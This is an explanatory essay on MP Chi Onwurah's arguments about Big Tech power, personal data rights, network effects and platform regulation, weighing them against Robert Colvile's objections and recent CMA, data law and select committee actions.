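# Chi Onwurah on the power of large technology companies and regulation in the public interest

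## Onwurah's career and her explanation of how networks concentrate power

Dame Chi Onwurah is a British Labour politician and former telecoms engineer. She has been an MP for a Newcastle seat since 2010, and since September 2024 she has chaired the Commons committee that scrutinises the government's science and technology policy. Since at least 2016 she has argued that many more people should share the power held by Big Tech, the few very large, mostly American companies such as Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. She wants people to control the data about them, and she wants elected institutions to decide what the companies owe the public.

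Her case draws on her working life. She graduated in electrical engineering from Imperial College London in 1987. She then worked as an engineer and product manager at Nortel and Cable & Wireless, held director's posts at two smaller telecoms firms and became a partner in a US consultancy developing mobile phone markets in Nigeria and South Africa, according to a profile from Newcastle University. From 2004 to 2010 she was head of technology for telecoms at Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. The Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge describes her remit there as technology strategy for telecoms, broadband and the internet. She told a House of Lords inquiry, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Freedom of expression online* (2021), that she had spent 20 years building networks before Ofcom, though the dates fit 17 better. Her 2018 claim of "23 years working in tech" is right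 if it includes her years at Ofcom.

At Ofcom, Onwurah oversaw the development of Physical Infrastructure Access, a rule that lets rival companies run their own fibre through BT's ducts and along its poles. The rule has enabled competition and wider fibre coverage, according to *Chi Onwurah*, a speaker's biography from NIHR, Britain's public funder of health research. This work bears on much of what she has argued since, because she entered politics having seen a regulator reduce one company's control of a network by setting terms of access to it.

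Onwurah entered Parliament at the 2010 election, when Labour lost power, and spent the next 14 years in opposition, nearly all of them on the front bench. She shadowed innovation and science from 2010 to 2013, industrial strategy and science from 2016 to 2020, and science and digital policy from 2020 to 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *Spurned ex-shadow minister takes science select committee role* (2024). Between 2013 and 2016 she held shadow Cabinet Office and digital economy briefs. When Labour won in July 2024, Keir Starmer gave the post of science minister to Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. Two months later MPs elected Onwurah chair of the science select committee, defeating her Labour colleague Dawn Butler by 377 votes to 183.

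### What a select committee can do

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or peers, excluding ministers, that takes evidence and publishes recommendations. According to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*, the government commits to answering each report within 60 days but often takes longer, and it does not have to follow the recommendations. It typically accepts some and scales back others. For example, in 2026 ministers agreed to publish a new map of the country's innovation clusters but insisted that regional work stay "secondary" for the Catapults, a set of national innovation centres, according to Wired-Gov's *Government agrees to improve tracking of regional innovation*.

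Committees can also send for people and papers. They cannot compel ministers or other MPs to attend, and according to the Institute for Government, it is generally accepted that they have no real means of enforcing a summons on anyone else, so they rely on good will and the fear of bad publicity. In *Why I hope Elon Musk accepts my invitation to address MPs*, Onwurah (2024) explained that the committee's first inquiry with her as chair would examine social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms after that summer's riots. Musk responded on X, which he owns, that MPs would be summoned to America "to explain their censorship", and The Independent later reported that he had still not formally replied. Google, Meta, TikTok and X did send representatives in 2025, and the committee called all four back the following March.

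The committee's reports represent more than Onwurah's own opinions. Chairs normally try to get every member to agree a text, and if a committee publishes without unanimity, the minutes record who voted which way. The chair votes only to break a tie, under a resolution that Hansard dates to 1836. She can also make her views known by writing to ministers and talking to the press. In September 2026, Onwurah wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. In December 2026, she called for new rules through the press, as PoliticsHome's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026) reported.

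Sometimes several voices turn up in one short statement. In the Science and Technology Committee's *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (2026), Onwurah gave her own view that the outage exposed a lack of resilience. She then cited her committee's conclusion that public services depend heavily on a few US suppliers, and added that the government, in its reply, could not say how much it spent on IT. Only the middle part carries the authority of the whole committee. (The committee's name has changed too. It was the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee until after Andy Burnham, on becoming prime minister in summer 2026, announced the break-up of the department it shadowed.)

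### The new intermediaries

Onwurah set out her analysis in May 2016 in *It’s not the shared economy, stupid*, an essay for the Labour-supporting website LabourList. She disliked the phrase "sharing economy". She pointed out that an Uber driver sells a passenger space in her car rather than sharing it, and Uber acts as the intermediary. Facebook and Google similarly stand between their users and the advertisers who want to reach them. Onwurah called these companies "new intermediaries". The more common term is platforms, meaning online services that connect groups of users and set the terms between them.

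Writing as a network engineer, Onwurah said that networks tend to concentrate power, which is why the state usually owns or heavily regulates electricity, telecoms and rail. She said networks can also spread power, and gave as examples the Arab Spring, citizen science and TheyWorkForYou, a website that lets voters follow what their MPs do. She saw whether the platforms would concentrate power or spread it as a political question.

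Onwurah attributed the concentration to "platform network economics" but did not explain the term. A network effect occurs when a service becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. Ten people on a messaging service can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. A new service with a slightly better product but no users gives people nobody to talk to. Uber's network effect runs between drivers and passengers. More drivers mean shorter waits, shorter waits bring more passengers, and more passengers attract drivers. Robert Colvile, director of the Centre for Policy Studies and co-author of the 2019 Conservative manifesto, gave evidence beside Onwurah in 2021 and described much the same mechanism. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that the giants got where they are by offering a very good product in markets where network effects reward monopoly.

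Her analogy with rail and electricity is imperfect, though. Those industries concentrate mainly because a second set of tracks or cables is very expensive and duplicates the first. A second social network costs far less to build, but it is hard to get people to switch to it. Network effects also vary in strength. An Uber driver in Coventry gains nothing from a passenger in Manchester and can keep a rival's app open on the same phone, so Uber's position is easier to challenge than Facebook's.

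Uber is a good example of what an intermediary controls. The driver owns the car and does the driving, but Uber's software matches her with passengers and sets the fare, and Uber keeps the record of both sides' behaviour. Neither the passenger nor the driver can inspect the calculation, and Onwurah complained in 2016 that no regulator could either. She later added that Uber had admitted knowing that people will pay more when their phone battery is low, and that it also knows when the battery is low. She did not say that Uber had used this knowledge to raise a fare. She was fair enough to ask whether Uber exploits drivers or frees them from the high fees and entry barriers of the taxi trade. She answered that the driver is "certainly not in a position of power". That is hard to dispute, but it leaves the question of earnings open, because a driver can have little power over Uber and still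 be better off than she was renting a cab.

Onwurah's LabourList essay then described five "battlefields". The first was identity, meaning who controls the many versions of a person that banks, dating apps and social networks hold. The second was data, where her example was a minister's statement that energy companies would own the readings from household smart meters. The third was algorithms, the secret rules by which Amazon or Google decides what to show people. The fourth was employment, meaning the driver's position against Uber. The fifth was inclusion, because she thought a digital economy that left people offline would resemble an eighteenth-century democracy for a narrow elite. Her model for a response was the early Labour movement, which bargained collectively because taking on employers one at a time had not worked. She also wrote favourably of the Luddites, who, she said, wanted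 a say in how the new machines would work.

### Why the internet centralised

Eight months later she was more pessimistic about where things were heading, and she offered a history. In *2017 is the year we realise we've been doing the Internet wrong*, Onwurah (2017) began with an app that a Manchester start-up, Reason Digital, was developing to warn sex workers about nearby attacks. The obvious design would track every user in a central database and send each one the relevant alerts, but that database would also help anyone who wanted to find the women. So the developers kept each woman's location on her own phone, which selected the relevant alerts.

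Onwurah asked why almost no popular app works like this, and she gave three reasons. The first is technical. When broadband was slow and devices unreliable, it made sense to send as little data as possible and run the service from the centre. Services have stayed centralised even though those limits have mostly gone. The second is that a small group of well-off white male engineers built the apps, and many had a libertarian streak that put technology above the state. She recalled many meetings where she was often the only woman and early internet pioneers campaigned against filters on pornography. The third is political. The apps developed under a consensus that the state should get out of the way, and she had been part of it. At Ofcom, she wrote, "we strove valiantly, day and night, to avoid any regulation of the internet", including rules to protect consumers.

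That admission is the best evidence in the essay, because Onwurah had direct knowledge and no reason to flatter herself. It is also hard to reconcile with the treatment of ducts and poles, since the same regulator was ready to write detailed rules for the wires but did not regulate the services running over them. The admission cannot establish that regulation would have produced a less concentrated internet, because nobody tried it.

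The other two causes are less convincing. Slow broadband explains how centralisation began, but by her own account broadband is now largely fixed, so something else must sustain centralisation. The obvious candidates are network effects and an advertising business that needs the data in one place, and neither is among her three causes. Her point about designers doesn't fit her own chronology. She admired the underlying internet of the 1970s and the web that followed for having no central control, yet the engineers who built them were hardly a cross-section of society. By the time of Facebook and Uber, who was paying and what they expected in return had changed. Onwurah partly concedes this when she says that libertarianism was interesting while tech was the economy's poor relation and became self-serving once tech was rich.

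Reason Digital's design also has limits. A phone can check a list of incidents against its own location without sharing that location. Matching a passenger with the nearest driver is harder, because some part of the system has to compare two people's positions. Onwurah's example shows that centralisation is sometimes a choice, but not that it generally is.

Onwurah's argument about designers explains what software does to people better than it explains who ends up owning the market. She told the Communications and Digital Committee in 2021 that algorithms "industrialise bias". A skewed model repeats the same error for everyone it processes, so it can wrong far more people than a single prejudiced official. She traced the bias to the training data and to the developers themselves, and gave the example of facial recognition, where the training data tends to favour men and leave out minorities.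 Her point about data is the stronger one, since a mixed team training a system on the same skewed photographs would get the same errors unless somebody thought to look for them. Her answer is that a mixed team is more likely to look, which is plausible, but she offered the peers no study to support it. She instead described a visit to Google or Facebook (she had forgotten which) where nearly all the canteen staff came from ethnic minorities and none of the engineers in the meeting did. Her hosts were astonished when she suggested training some of the canteen staff.

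Colvile doubted that design was the root of bad behaviour online. After years around newspaper comment threads, he suggested that perhaps "the problem is the people, not the technology". He also found it hard to show that dominant companies harm people when their services are excellent and cost users nothing directly. Onwurah agreed about the benefits but held that concentrated market power is a harm in itself, because it reduces innovation and competition. She also noted that engineers have known a series of "evil empires", from IBM through Microsoft and Apple to Google. If each gave way to the next, concentration is less permanent than she implied in 2016, when she warned of a system about to harden. She herself concluded that competition can bring challengers to today's giants, provided the state puts the right rules and rights in place.

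### Engineers as the new bankers

In *Time is running out for the government*, Onwurah (2018) wrote that "engineers became the new bankers" in 2017. She argued that governments of the 1980s and 1990s had regulated finance too lightly because they could not challenge powerful interests and were blinded by the complexity of derivatives, hedge funds and Black-Scholes, a formula for pricing options. She admitted that the last Labour government had not done enough to correct these errors, and said Conservative ministers were now repeating them with technology. As evidence, she cited their industrial strategy, which she said treated regulation only as something to cut or simplify and relied on technology to keep people healthy and make the trains run on time without much public money.

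The comparison describes how politicians behave fairly well. Her Ofcom confession describes this sort of deference, which took place mostly under Labour. But the same essay opens with examples of authorities that had not been dazzled. The European Commission had fined Google €2.4 billion, a German authority had ruled Facebook's data collection anti-competitive, and Transport for London had demanded better safety practices from Uber. None of these was the British government, so the examples don't undermine her narrower complaint about ministers, but they do suggest that complexity was a poor excuse.

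The comparison is much weaker on the danger. Banks caused damage in 2008 by failing. They had borrowed heavily, losses spread from one bank to another, and governments paid because people would otherwise have lost their savings and the payments system would have collapsed. The harms Onwurah attributes to platforms mostly grow when the company succeeds. Dependence on a few suppliers comes closest to the banking case, since one fault can stop work in thousands of organisations at once, as in the Microsoft outage of November 2026. But email returns once the servers are running again, whereas an insolvent bank does not recover. The remedies therefore differ too. Making a bank hold more capital guards against collapse, but this has no counterpart for a company whose customers stay because everyone else is there. Onwurah warned that the consequences for the economy "may be just as dire", but nearly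 nine years later no platform's failure has cost the public anything like as much as the bank rescues.

Onwurah is not hostile to the industry; her quarrel is over who gets to decide how technology is used and what rights people have. In *The Government is replacing an infatuation with the money-makers*, a second version of the same argument, she declared "I am a tech evangelist" and ranked technology alongside politics as the most important driver of progress. She told the peers in 2021 that technology can do just about anything people want, and that the real question is what they want it to do and what rights they should have.

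Party politics has some influence on how she applies the test. In 2018 she mocked Conservative ministers for expecting technology to make everything better. With Labour in office, Onwurah's *Defining our optimal role in the global AI ecosystem* (2025) praised the government for telling "a positive story" about AI. She argued that Labour talked of shaping the technology for the public good, whereas the Conservatives had, in her view, expected it to bring benefits by itself. By September 2026 she was less patient with that story, and borrowed Burnham's campaign slogan to ask how tech was working "For Us" in PoliticsHome's *We must legislate to ensure the AI revolution delivers for us all* (2026).

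## Who should control personal data, and how to open platform markets

Onwurah wanted people to control their own data before she began challenging the platforms. In *Click here for Social Justice*, Creasy and Onwurah (2014), then both shadow ministers, said Labour was determined that every citizen should "control their own data". They also wanted intermediaries to help people pool their data for public benefit, and neither idea required anyone to own the data.

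### From property to rights

Two years later, in September 2016, Onwurah took up the question of ownership. In *Data is the new property*, she compared people's lives online to a house they had built themselves, but which anyone could walk into and companies held freehold, which in English law means owning the building and its land outright. Her main example was again the smart meter, whose readings show when a household makes tea, when the children go to sleep and when someone locks the back door. She complained that the energy secretary had not known who owned the readings. In the essay she asked for "a progressive ownership framework" but did not say what it would contain. She repeated the request in the Commons, according to Hansard's *Digital Economy Bill*.

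An owner can usually keep other people out of her property, use it as she likes and sell it permanently. Meter readings don't fit this model well. They describe everyone in the house, so the readings of a couple with two teenagers would have four owners who might disagree. The supplier also needs some of the readings to work out the bill. A buyer can copy data endlessly, so someone who sells hers and regrets it has no real way of getting it back. Onwurah said she liked being able to choose who comes into a home and what outsiders see through the curtains, but a tenant can have most of that control over access without owning the home.

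By April 2021 Onwurah had stopped describing data as property. When a peer on the Communications and Digital Committee suggested to her that Big Tech's use of data was a mass violation of rights, she replied that the idea "falls down" because nobody had defined the rights. She thought the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that Britain kept after Brexit, did a lot but had taken seven years to make and did not look ahead. She wanted people to have clear rights over their data and practical ways to share it, and she described two such ways.

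The first was a sharing app, modelled on open banking. Under open banking, a customer can tell her bank to let another company, such as a budgeting service, read her account, and the bank sends the data over a secure connection. Onwurah's app would do this for all kinds of personal data. The user would state her wishes once, perhaps with one rule for health data, another for finance and a third for what she watches on Netflix, and the app would apply them to each request. Onwurah proposed this in reply to people who say that nobody has time to manage their own data. Whether the app served its users would depend on who paid for it, because a provider that earned a commission on every transfer would have a reason to steer them towards saying yes.

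Her other proposal was the data trust, a body that manages many people's data on terms they have agreed to. She imagined people letting a trust use their daily temperature only to support the NHS. The trust's managers would check each request against the agreed terms and could refuse on behalf of all members. A company loses almost nothing when one person refuses its terms, but it might change them to keep a hundred thousand people. The idea follows the same logic as the collective bargaining she had admired in 2016, and it has the same drawback, because each member is bound by the group's decisions.

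Onwurah's change from property to rights was mostly one of wording. She had called for people to control their data in 2014, before she described it as property, and had already outlined a role for intermediaries. Her 2016 essay never proposed a market in which people sell their data. By 2021 she had added some means of putting these ideas into practice. She kept one idea that sounds like ownership, that the value of shared data should go to citizens, but did not explain how the money would reach them.

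The idea of personal data as property has also reappeared in Onwurah's work. In September 2026, her *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* set out a bill to stop companies modelling a person without explicit consent. Among her foreign examples was a Tennessee law that makes a person's voice and likeness property, which the holder can freely sell or license. This fits poorly with her slogan that there is "only one you", because a singer who sells the rights to her voice gives up the control that Onwurah wants to protect. The bill itself relies on consent, so she seems to be citing the examples to support it rather than returning to her 2016 position.

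### Keeping data on the phone

Reason Digital's safety app protects people in another way, because the company never collects its users' locations. Onwurah did not compare the app point by point with the central database the developers rejected, but the consequences of each follow from its design.

| | Central database | Location kept on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see it | Any employee with access, for every user | The user, and anyone who gets into her phone |
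| Who can sell it | The company, or whoever later buys the company | Nobody at the company, which has no location records |
| What a thief can take | Every user's movements, in one break-in | One woman's movements, one phone at a time |

The design still reveals some information. A woman who reports an attack has to say where it happened. If her phone requests alerts only for her own district, the company learns which district she is in, so it is safer to send every phone the whole city's list and filter it there. Her mobile operator knows roughly where she is in any case. The design is weakest against someone close to her, because a violent partner who can unlock the phone may find a record that he could never have got from a well-guarded database.

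Still, keeping locations on the phone is clearly better against the danger the developers had in mind, a stranger hunting for many women at once. Users also don't have to read a privacy policy and check that the company follows it. But the company could later release an update that sends locations to a server, and users would then need a legal right to object.

### Inferences from other people's data

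The best argument against treating data as property is that an organisation can use data about other people to draw conclusions about someone who has refused consent. The technology-policy specialist Martin Tisné made this argument in *It's time for a bill of data rights* (2018). Suppose a lender learns from its existing customers that people with a certain postcode and phone model often miss payments. It can then turn down a new applicant who matches, and she owns none of the data behind the decision. Tisné wanted rights against surveillance, hidden manipulation and unfair discrimination that would apply whoever the data came from.

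His argument refutes the 2016 slogan, and an example Onwurah gave that year supports him. She avoided using Facebook as her main way of talking to constituents because someone who "liked" her views on debt relief might then see an advert for a pawnbroker. The harm is the guess about the constituent's finances, which owning the "like" would not prevent.

Tisné's point is also an objection to the sharing app, which controls only the data its user hands over. A data trust is a little better, but a company can usually learn a pattern from a few thousand people, so the trust would have to include nearly everyone to keep the pattern secret.

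Onwurah's 2026 bill comes closer to an answer because it covers the model as well as the data that goes into it. The long title of the UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026) refers to software that uses personal data to model a person's "preferences or behaviours". The lender might need the applicant's permission to make its guess under that wording, though it could argue that it had modelled a postcode rather than a person.

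The bill is too broad. Onwurah (2026), in *Dame Chi Onwurah MP brings to Parliament a ground-breaking bill*, said its definition would cover any algorithm or model that includes people's preferences. That seems to include an online grocer's list of a customer's usual purchases. If every such list needs explicit consent, people will probably click "agree" as automatically as they do for cookies.

She presented the bill as a step beyond the right to reset algorithms, which her committee had recommended in 2025 and which she said had not been introduced. The bill is hers, not the committee's. It is unlikely to pass without government support, according to *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says* (Howse, 2026).

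### Colvile's case that the problem is smaller

At the 2021 hearing, Robert Colvile thought the worry about data was overdone. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that users had joined willingly and accepted the terms, even if they had not read them. If the platforms depended on violating people's rights, he would have expected a very large class action. He also thought one person's data was worth little, and that charging companies for data would not raise the estimated tens of billions of pounds for public services.

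The second of these points undermines the first. If each person's data is worth a few pounds, hardly anyone will go to court over it, so the lack of a lawsuit is weak evidence that people have no grievance. Consent is also weak when nobody reads the terms and all of a person's friends use the service.

His argument about the money is stronger. British firms spent more than £10 billion on Google search advertising in a year, according to SCL's *CMA proposes package of measures to improve Google search services in UK*. That is roughly £145 per person before Google's costs, and much of it pays for ads matched to what someone has just typed rather than to a stored profile. Even taking all of it would not raise tens of billions. Citizens would therefore probably receive only modest sums if the value of data flowed back to them, as Onwurah hopes, although people can have good reasons to control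 information that would sell for very little.

Colvile's most interesting objection was that privacy law had protected large technology companies. He said GDPR had "banned data portability", which is literally wrong, since the law gives people a right to move their own data. His point was that a user can't take her friends' data to a new social network, because they have privacy rights too, and so the new network starts empty. He added that a large company that stops tracking people with cookies may already have enough data to manage without them, while smaller advertising firms do not.

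Onwurah did not really answer Colvile's complaint about the friends people leave behind when they switch platforms. She compared data rules to the safety rules for a children's soft play area, which nobody would scrap to help small firms, and said the state should help small firms comply. Her answer addresses only the cost of compliance.

### What UK data law now provides

People in Britain have no general ownership of the data about them. Under the UK GDPR they can ask to see and correct it, and in some circumstances to delete or move it. Companies can sometimes use data without consent, on other legal grounds such as their "legitimate interests". The law therefore defines data rights, contrary to what Onwurah implied in 2021, but it gives people much less than full control over who uses their data and for what.

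The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, brings her sharing apps closer. The bill's long title, in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), begins with "access to customer data and business data". The Act lets ministers extend something like open banking to other industries through smart data schemes. An energy scheme could let a household send its meter readings to a company of its choice without anyone first settling who owned them.

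Onwurah congratulated the minister on the bill, as Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* records. The Open Data Institute, which campaigns for wider access to data, was also pleased, but in *Second reading shows promising signs on Data (Use and Access) Bill* it asked for more attention to making data available to citizens as well as organisations.

Neither law creates data trusts, though people can still set one up under ordinary contract or trust law. They do seem to need some sort of representative. Under the previous government, Onwurah asked the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, how an earlier data bill would empower citizens. He replied that modern technology leaves people knowing so much less than the companies that they need strong advocates such as his office, according to Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (First sitting) Debate*.

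### How to weaken a network's hold

People can have rights over their data and still have no other platform to move to. In 2021, a peer asked Onwurah what the Digital Markets Unit, a new part of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), should do first. She chose digital advertising, then interoperability, then enforcement powers.

Advertising matters because it pays for nearly everything else a platform does. More users give the platform more data, which lets it sell better-targeted adverts, and the income pays for improvements that attract more users. Rules that let rival advertising firms compete for that income would slow this cycle, though Onwurah did not say which rules she wanted. She did say that when small businesses in Newcastle moved online during the pandemic, Google and Facebook controlled the "digital footfall", the online equivalent of customers walking past a shop.

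Interoperability, the ability of competing services to exchange data or messages, weakens the network effect most directly. A closed messaging service with ten users lets each of them talk to only nine people, but if it can exchange messages with a service that has forty million users, each of them can talk to those forty million as well. Telephone companies have long worked this way, so customers don't need to choose the company their family uses. Interoperability also avoids much of the problem Colvile saw with GDPR, because people can switch services without their friends having to move too. He called it "fantastically important", so the two witnesses agreed on this remedy.

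Enforcement powers alone do not change a network, but a dominant company has little reason to connect its rivals unless someone can force it to. Onwurah said that in 2021 the unit had "lots of recommendations and no enforcement".

Colvile doubted that any of this would have more than a marginal effect on search. Microsoft had spent billions on Bing, and he suggested that few people had ever used it. He also feared that regulators would treat the large technology companies as permanent utilities, which would keep the market from changing.

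### What the CMA has done

Parliament has since granted the third item on her list. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, passed under a Conservative government, took effect in January 2025. It lets the CMA designate a company that has substantial and entrenched market power and a strategic position in a digital activity, and set binding rules for it. The CMA's *Introduction to the consultation* says the company must also have turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide, and that designation does not imply wrongdoing or automatically bring restrictions. The Act is more cautious than Onwurah's view that market power is a harm in itself, because the CMA has to show that each rule is proportionate.

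The CMA has designated Google in search and search advertising, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms. It imposed its first rule in June 2026. Google had been using the web pages it collects for search in its AI features, including the AI Overviews that answer a question above the usual links. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) found that publishers had too little choice about this. Google must now let publishers withhold their pages from its generative AI without ranking those pages lower in ordinary search results. It must also credit publishers clearly when it uses their work and give them figures on how readers respond.

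The rule also bears on Onwurah's data argument. Newspapers already own the copyright in their articles, but that did not give them a real choice while Google handled more than 90% of British searches. The CMA gave publishers a specific power to refuse one use of their content and barred Google from punishing them for refusing. If national newspapers needed that protection, an individual with a property right in her browsing history would have little hope of bargaining.

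The rule does not make Google pay. In January, before imposing it, the CMA said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) that it would wait 12 months to see how its first measures worked before deciding whether to act on fair terms. Google has until early March 2027 to make all the changes, so it is too soon to know whether publishers will gain much. An opinion piece on LabourList cited Google's plan to pilot the controls in Britain before offering them worldwide as an encouraging sign. One pilot is weak evidence, but it does count against the fear that firm rules will drive the companies out.

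Two more rules followed a fortnight later. One requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective criteria and to warn businesses of significant changes. The other looks a lot like Onwurah's sharing app. According to the CMA, a user signs up with another company, connects her Google account and explicitly authorises the transfer, and Google then sends that company her search history. But she must do this separately for each company, and the CMA's examples of what she might get in return are travel suggestions, discounts and cashback. Google already offered the tool voluntarily, so the rule mainly stops Google from withdrawing it.

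In early November, Wraight (2026) reported in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* that a fourth rule was still pending. Under this rule, people with Android phones or the Chrome browser would choose a search service at first use and see a prompt every year afterwards. The CMA (2026) widened the proposal in September to include AI assistants, naming ChatGPT and Perplexity as examples of what people now use to search. The emergence of these assistants counts against Colvile's view that rivals to Google search were hardly worth attempting. They do not fully support Onwurah's view either, because she expected competition to follow the right regulation, and these rivals arrived before it.

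Her first two priorities have fared worse. None of the three rules in force covers the sale of adverts, and the ranking rule leaves out sponsored results. No social network has been designated, so nobody can order Facebook to exchange messages with a competitor. The nearest thing is Apple's voluntary commitment of February 2026, described in Steptoe's *The tiger awakes*, to give developers a way to request access to iPhone and iPad functions.

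The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), an American technology-policy centre, criticised the CMA's original search proposals. KGI's *Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) argued that the rules would do little to help new search engines enter the market because they did not address Google's payments to be the default on other companies' phones and browsers. The peer who questioned Onwurah in 2021 had suggested limiting those payments as a possible priority, but she did not take up the idea, which looks like an omission, at least on search.

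### Do businesses feel the harm?

Onwurah answered Colvile's doubts about consumer harm by pointing to lost innovation, but she gave the peers no measurements. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, has since tried to provide some. The pollster Opinium surveyed 417 businesses online in June and July 2026 for IPPR's *Big tech market power holds us back* (2026). It found that 79% worried about large technology companies using their dominance to limit competition, and 68% said leaving their main technology provider would be costly, disruptive or impossible. More than a third had decided in the past two years not to offer a product because a major technology company dominated the market.

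That last figure is the most useful because it concerns something the firms say they did. The figure of 72% for firms that said stronger competition measures would let them cut prices or improve products is much weaker evidence. It is an average across three proposals, and a firm that could cut its prices might keep the profit instead.

Opinium surveyed only firms that rely significantly on large platforms or digital infrastructure and left out sole traders, so the results do not describe British business in general. With 417 respondents, each percentage could be off by about five points through chance alone. IPPR, which campaigns for bolder enforcement, designed the questions. Its *Bottleneck Britain* argues that the 2024 Act is sound and that senior politicians have failed to back it.

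The survey makes Onwurah's claim about innovation more believable than it was in 2021, but it does not settle the argument with Colvile, who was talking about consumers. Some of the shelved products may have been better or cheaper than what customers already had, and others may have been worse copies of it, but the published figures do not separate the two.

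## Whether law or the companies should set the rules for platforms and AI

The CMA's powers cover competition. They do not settle which posts Facebook may promote, or how a company should test an AI model before releasing it. The companies still decide much of this themselves, an arrangement known as self-governance. Onwurah gave her fullest case against it in April 2021, when a peer asked her what obligations came with being today's public square. Her replies to the Communications and Digital Committee amount to an argument in five steps:

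1. People use the large platforms as they use a public square, to exchange ideas.
2. A civil authority controls a real square, which makes its rules legitimate. Facebook has no such legitimacy, and Parliament has not adapted the law to its power.
3. What a platform owes people depends on what rights they have, and nobody has defined their digital rights.
4. Companies that chose their own obligations would "mark their own homework".
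5. Legislation should therefore define the rights and set the obligations.

The third step overstates the gap in data law but is more accurate about speech. The Human Rights Act 1998 protects free expression from interference "by public authority". A council that bans a speaker from its square may have to justify the ban in court, whereas Facebook can usually remove the same speaker under its terms of service.

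The fourth step rules out leaving the rules to the companies, but it doesn't show that Parliament has to set them. Meta set up an Oversight Board whose decisions on individual posts bind the company. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) reports that the board found Meta had wrongly left up three posts during the riots of summer 2024. So a company can let an outside body judge its decisions, and that body can rule against it. But the board ruled in April 2025, more than eight months after the riots, and Meta could have chosen not to have a board.

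Onwurah wanted the law to make platforms protect free speech, protect people from harm and ensure that different voices are heard. Otherwise, she said, the strongest and loudest dominate. These duties can conflict. Deleting an abusive reply, for example, protects its target but restricts its author's speech, so somebody has to decide which matters more. Her argument is strongest on this point, because voters can remove MPs who get the balance wrong but cannot remove Meta's executives.

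Robert Colvile thought the analogy was imperfect because there are thousands of online squares and people can move between them. He noted that Donald Trump could still get his message heard after being banned from one. Baroness Bull replied that most people on the smaller platforms are on Facebook too. Network effects support her point, since banned speakers can move to another site but, unless they are as prominent as a former president, can't take their audience with them.

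### Anonymity

Onwurah would keep online anonymity. She told the peers that people may have good reasons to hide their names, such as their sexuality or a repressive government. She wanted users to be able to choose whether to see anonymous comments. She also wanted platforms to guarantee that users who share their identity can choose to deal only with others who have done the same. She saw identity as a matter of degree. For example, a mortgage lender asks for months of salary details that nobody needs to provide to buy a yoghurt.

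This would spare a woman some of the abuse when hundreds of strangers target her. It would not stop them from spreading lies about her to everybody else, and people with good reasons for anonymity would lose part of their audience. Using a real name also doesn't guarantee good manners. Colvile, who also opposed a ban on anonymous speech, knew charming people in politics who became "complete raving nutcases" online, and he thought likes and retweets encouraged them.

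### Censorship by proxy and bad examples

Colvile mainly worried that governments would use the companies to suppress speech they did not dare to ban. He compared this to hiring a private security force to keep Canary Wharf pristine. A moderator judging a nasty but probably lawful post will take it down if the company risks a fine only for leaving it up. Colvile expected this caution to chill free speech over time. He also pointed out that moderation is expensive, so strict rules could protect Facebook from smaller rivals that can't afford it. He wanted governments either to ban seriously harmful speech or to leave it alone, and to punish platforms only for repeated failures after a warning.

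Onwurah was voting in the Commons when he said this, so she did not answer it. Her proposed duty to protect free speech would help if a company could also be fined for removing lawful posts, but she did not call for such a fine. It would give moderators a reason to hesitate before removing a post.

She did hear his other objection, that repressive governments copy British rules and then cite Britain as their excuse. When Baroness Bull asked for an example, he could only "remember something about Turkey". Onwurah replied that Britain should not design its rules around what other regimes might do, and should get more involved in setting international standards instead of leaving them to private companies. She was right that the risk of imitation isn't reason enough to reject every law. But a repressive government would find a power to suppress lawful posts much more useful than a duty to explain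 how an algorithm ranks them.

### What the committee asked the companies

Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined the 2024 riots as a case. On 29 July a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. Within hours, social media users gave the killer a false name and called him a Muslim asylum seeker. X listed the name as trending and TikTok suggested it as a search. False or unfounded claims about him had 155 million impressions on X by 9 August, according to evidence the committee received.

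In February 2025 the committee questioned Google, Meta, TikTok and X. The companies described crisis teams and large numbers of deletions, including 24,000 posts that Meta had removed for violence and incitement. Meta, TikTok and X could not tell MPs whether the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law that makes Ofcom the regulator of social media, would have changed their responses if it had been fully in force. The committee also asked how the recommendation algorithms worked, but the major platforms did not give it a detailed, up-to-date account.

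MPs asked whether the companies had profited from the unrest, which Meta, TikTok and X denied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that adverts beside certain right-wing figures' posts on X could have earned about £28,000 a day. That is a trivial sum for a company of X's size, so it is hard to believe that anyone there left the posts up for the money. The committee's broader claim is more plausible, that a system that promotes whatever holds people's attention will promote an inflammatory lie without anyone choosing to.

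A website called Channel3Now published the false name alongside genuine police statements, and within an hour 270 accounts on X had repeated it. Google told the committee that two days later it stopped the site from earning advertising money. It did not answer when MPs asked how much Google and the site had made.

The committee reported in July 2025. Eleven MPs from three parties belonged to it, and the five who attended the final meeting, one of them a Conservative, agreed the text without a recorded vote. They set out five principles for regulation: public safety, free and safe expression, responsibility, control and transparency. They then asked the government to:

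- make platforms demote misinformation that fact-checkers have identified, where it could cause significant harm
- make them assess and report the risks from content that is legal but harmful
- bring generative AI services, such as chatbots, under online safety law and require permanent labels on what they produce
- set up a regulator for digital advertising that the industry does not fund
- commission research with full access to the algorithms, and let Ofcom fine companies up to 10% of worldwide revenue if it shows significant harm and they fail to act

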